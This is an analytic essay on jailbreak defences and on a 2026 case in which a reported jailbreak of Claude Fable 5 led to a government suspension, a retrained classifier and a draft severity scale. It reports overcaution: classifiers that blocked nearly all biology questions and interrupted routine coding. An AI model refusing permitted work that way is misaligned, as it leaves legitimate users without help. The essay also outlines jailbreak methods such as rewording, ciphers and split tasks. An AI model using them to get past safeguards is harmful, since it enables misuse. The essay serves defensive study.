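Dual-use content, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, is hard for any content guard to handle. If the rules forbid it, chemists and security engineers lose a useful tool, as the 26% error rate on difficult chemistry questions suggests. A developer may choose to accept such refusals, as with the guards for Claude Fable 5. If the rules permit it, attackers can ask for it too. A guard that also recognises known jailbreaks can allow the plain question and block the same question when it is disguised in a way that legitimate users rarely need.

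This doesn't help when an attacker rewords a forbidden question as an innocent one. That was one of the two most successful methods in the 2025 red-teaming, along with drawing out very long answers that earned points for detail. Anthropic thinks many of the resulting answers were much less useful than their scores implied. Still, an innocent-sounding question has no jailbreak form for a guard to learn, so the defender has to refine the content rules or look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations.

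When attackers hide the meaning of a conversation, even a content guard has to learn to recognize the form of the attack. Anthropic trained its input classifier to block attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the coded messages contain. In effect, the classifier learned to block a family of jailbreaks, because this training later helped against scattered requests too. When the model puts the pieces of such a request together, the result often resembles a cipher. However, the classifier also blocks people who want to play with ciphers.

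Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. Anthropic doesn't find this very reassuring, since the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could design a disguise that lowers performance less.

Attackers can also target the guard itself, as the strengthened many-shot attack in RapidResponseBench did. Rules about chemical weapons don't cover text addressed to the guard, but a defender who finds one example can generate variants and train the guard to ignore or block them. Training on variants can't fix faults in the surrounding software. In the 2025 prototype, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the guard had flagged an answer, which made one red-teamer seem to have found a universal jailbreak.

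### Using both

Anthropic names rapid response as a complement to Constitutional Classifiers, and the two combine easily because both produce labelled training examples. The content guard runs from the first day. When a jailbreak gets past it, the defender applies the same disguise to requests from every category the constitution forbids and every category it permits. The permitted requests provide the disguised harmless examples that were missing from Peng and colleagues' training data. If the jailbreak hides the answer as well as the request, each example should contain the whole exchange.

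The possible benefit is large. If the content guard stops 95% of new attacks, and a later update stops 93.6% of the modified versions that would still have succeeded, the share getting through is

0.05 × 0.064 = 0.32%.

The real share would probably be higher. Peng and colleagues measured the 93.6% on attacks against a much weaker guard, and a jailbreak that can beat a strong guard may be harder to generalise from.

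How much to rely on content rules and how much on blocking families of jailbreak variants depends on the system. A developer worried about a few catastrophic topics should write detailed rules for those topics first, then use the families to fix gaps that red-teamers find. A company whose chatbot faces hundreds of milder harms may struggle to write good rules for all of them, and can get more from blocking the jailbreaks that its users share.

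## A reported jailbreak in a deployed model: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government restricted access to it because of one reported jailbreak. The government lifted the restriction 18 days later, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which it considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026),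 this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Before the release, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But SC Media reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a few hours. After about two days, it extended the jailbreak to attacks with several steps, though it never completed a long attack. The institute had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of test, so these times are a poor guide to how robust the safeguards were.

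Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic disputed the claim. The company said that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, that some of the published answers didn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only public information.

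According to Anthropic, the government acted on a different report. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12 the government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

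### The dispute

The government cited national security, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter didn't explain the concern in detail, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Still, there was a reasonable case for acting quickly, because only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 and one report couldn't show how far the bypass reached. The British testers had gone from single questions to multi-step attacks in just two days.

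The dispute may also have been partly about trust. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a press report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible, a change of attitude might be enough to restore access. This single anonymous source doesn't establish why the government acted.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a product over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases of leading models if the same standard applied to every developer. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

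Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and no exploit code. The results are good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have drawn more out of Fable 5 on harder targets.

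On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes them as operating and defending critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### The new classifier

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

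Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it arrived at the 99%, how many attempts it made, or whether it kept any variants out of the training data. "The specific technique" could mean Amazon's prompts repeated word for word, the same prompts aimed at other software, or reworded versions as well. A test that only repeated the original prompts would be easier to pass than any of the tests on unseen attacks described earlier.

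To show with 95% confidence that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts if all are blocked, or about 470 if one gets through. If the attempts are near-copies of one another, the tester needs many more.

Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish a rate. A classifier that recognised only Amazon's wording would rarely interrupt a programmer fixing an ordinary bug, so this one probably reacts to a wide range of requests that resemble the reported behaviour, and may also stop many variants. To show how broadly it works, Anthropic would have to report the block rate on variants absent from the training data and the share of ordinary coding sessions interrupted before and after the update.

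### The safety margin

Before the Amazon report, Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the bookshop, a chatbot with a safety margin might refuse to discuss the last five chapters of a novel, so a customer who tricked it into describing the first of those chapters still wouldn't know the ending.

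To see why this helps, suppose a classifier scores each request and blocks anything above 0.5. If a harmful request scores 0.9, a jailbreak has to lower the score by 0.4 to get through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.2, the jailbreak has to lower the score by 0.7, but the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. A disguise that hides the harm completely would get through at either threshold.

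After the return of Fable 5, Anthropic published more detail on what its cybersecurity classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as part of the margin |
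| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

Anthropic regards every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor, meaning each reached the margin or slightly beyond it but not the core harms. This rating fits the table for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, since other models could find them too. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic describes the work in the report as routine defence but lists writing exploits as high-risk.

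### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging the Amazon report. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting one for cybersecurity, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The answers match expert work or greatly speed up experts |
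| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it, for example if the model has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

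Breadth and ease of weaponisation largely determine how far a jailbreak can spread. An attacker with a broad technique can hit many targets and is more likely to get help with every step of a long attack. If the technique also works on the first try, people with little prompting skill can use it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. For lower levels, the draft helps staff decide what to fix first.

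Universality is a matter of degree on this scale. The launch announcement had defined a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or other tool that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. FAR.AI's 75% threshold is looser, so a jailbreak could count as universal in its tests without meeting Anthropic's definition.

The draft has no score for how easily attackers can reword a jailbreak after a fix. Two jailbreaks might be equally broad and easy to use, but one might stop working after the first update while attackers keep finding variants of the other that get through. Reviewers can raise a jailbreak's level if it has no quick fix, which partly addresses this. Measuring the block rate on held-out variants would make the judgement less subjective.

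Capability gain also depends on what other tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw. This comparison makes sense for judging how much one jailbreak adds to existing risks. But if several developers release models with similar weaknesses, each can cite the others' models to rate its own jailbreaks low, even as attackers' options grow.

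The technique would apparently have scored zero for capability gain, and therefore CJS-0, based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. Anthropic had a clear interest in a scale that gives this result, since the government had just taken its main product off the market. The scale may still rate this case correctly, but agreement from governments and rival developers would be stronger evidence of that than Anthropic's own rating.

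Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing. It keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks, so when someone reports a technique, it can look for earlier uses of it.

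### Counting old jailbreaks that still work

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and other flaws in AI systems, tests each new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. He attributes the suspension to Pliny's jailbreak, but Anthropic attributes it to the Amazon report.

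If the catalogue and the standard for success stay the same, a count like this works as a regression test, showing whether old jailbreaks still work on a new model. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the number of tries or the standard for success. The 130 successes would be 65% of a catalogue of 200 jailbreaks, but 6.5% of a catalogue of 2,000. The 11 that worked on Fable 5 might be variants from one family or come from 11 different families.

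The last count is especially hard to interpret because Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for flagged requests, and 91 of the catalogue's jailbreaks had worked on Opus 4.8. Hall doesn't explain how he counted a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 in a Fable 5 session.

The topic of the requests also matters. One of Anthropic's outside partners tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plain and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. This is compatible with 0DIN's result, because a catalogue may include requests on subjects that Fable 5's classifiers don't cover.

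The count also doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept revising their prompts in response to the model. A catalogue of old prompts resembles the fixed disguises, so its count could fall to zero while adaptive attacks still succeed.

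0DIN also sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, and Hall's article advertises it, so the company benefits if readers conclude that every new model needs this kind of test. The article credits Anthropic with a large improvement, but outsiders can't check the counts without the catalogue and the scoring rules.

### Changes from August to November

Anthropic spent the following months reducing false alarms. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, it rewrote the biology classifier's rules with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), these changes cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to another model.

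Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Developers had complained about these interventions, and the founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios they were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

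Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that any user may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, though Anthropic still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic thus allowed at least some of the behaviour at issue in the Amazon report. Fable 5.1's classifiers also interrupted defensive coding work less often than Fable 5's had at launch, but more often than those of Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

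To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cybersecurity exchanges and augmented them to imitate the kinds of jailbreak it was most concerned about. It then repeatedly added attacks from its automated red-teaming. The augmentation resembles proliferation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it started from jailbreaks reported by outsiders.

In an internal test, a language model acted as the attacker. It could send up to 400 requests, see when the safeguards had blocked it, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, so the company had apparently reduced false alarms without making this kind of attack easier.

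Outside testers found no universal jailbreak either. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits for known vulnerabilities and got none from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that were each harmless or educational. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Attacks like this are hard to treat as a jailbreak family because no single request contains a disguise that a guard could recognise. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results unaided, which would make Fable 5.1's contribution small.

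In September Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use, and that works on a model that gives attackers substantial new abilities. The claim is therefore narrower than saying it had found no universal jailbreak, because one that took an expert months to find might not qualify as critical.

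Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. It blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The 55% can't be combined with September's 60% reduction in cybersecurity interventions, which was measured per session and applied to some users. Organisations whose legitimate work Fable still blocks can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which were recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).
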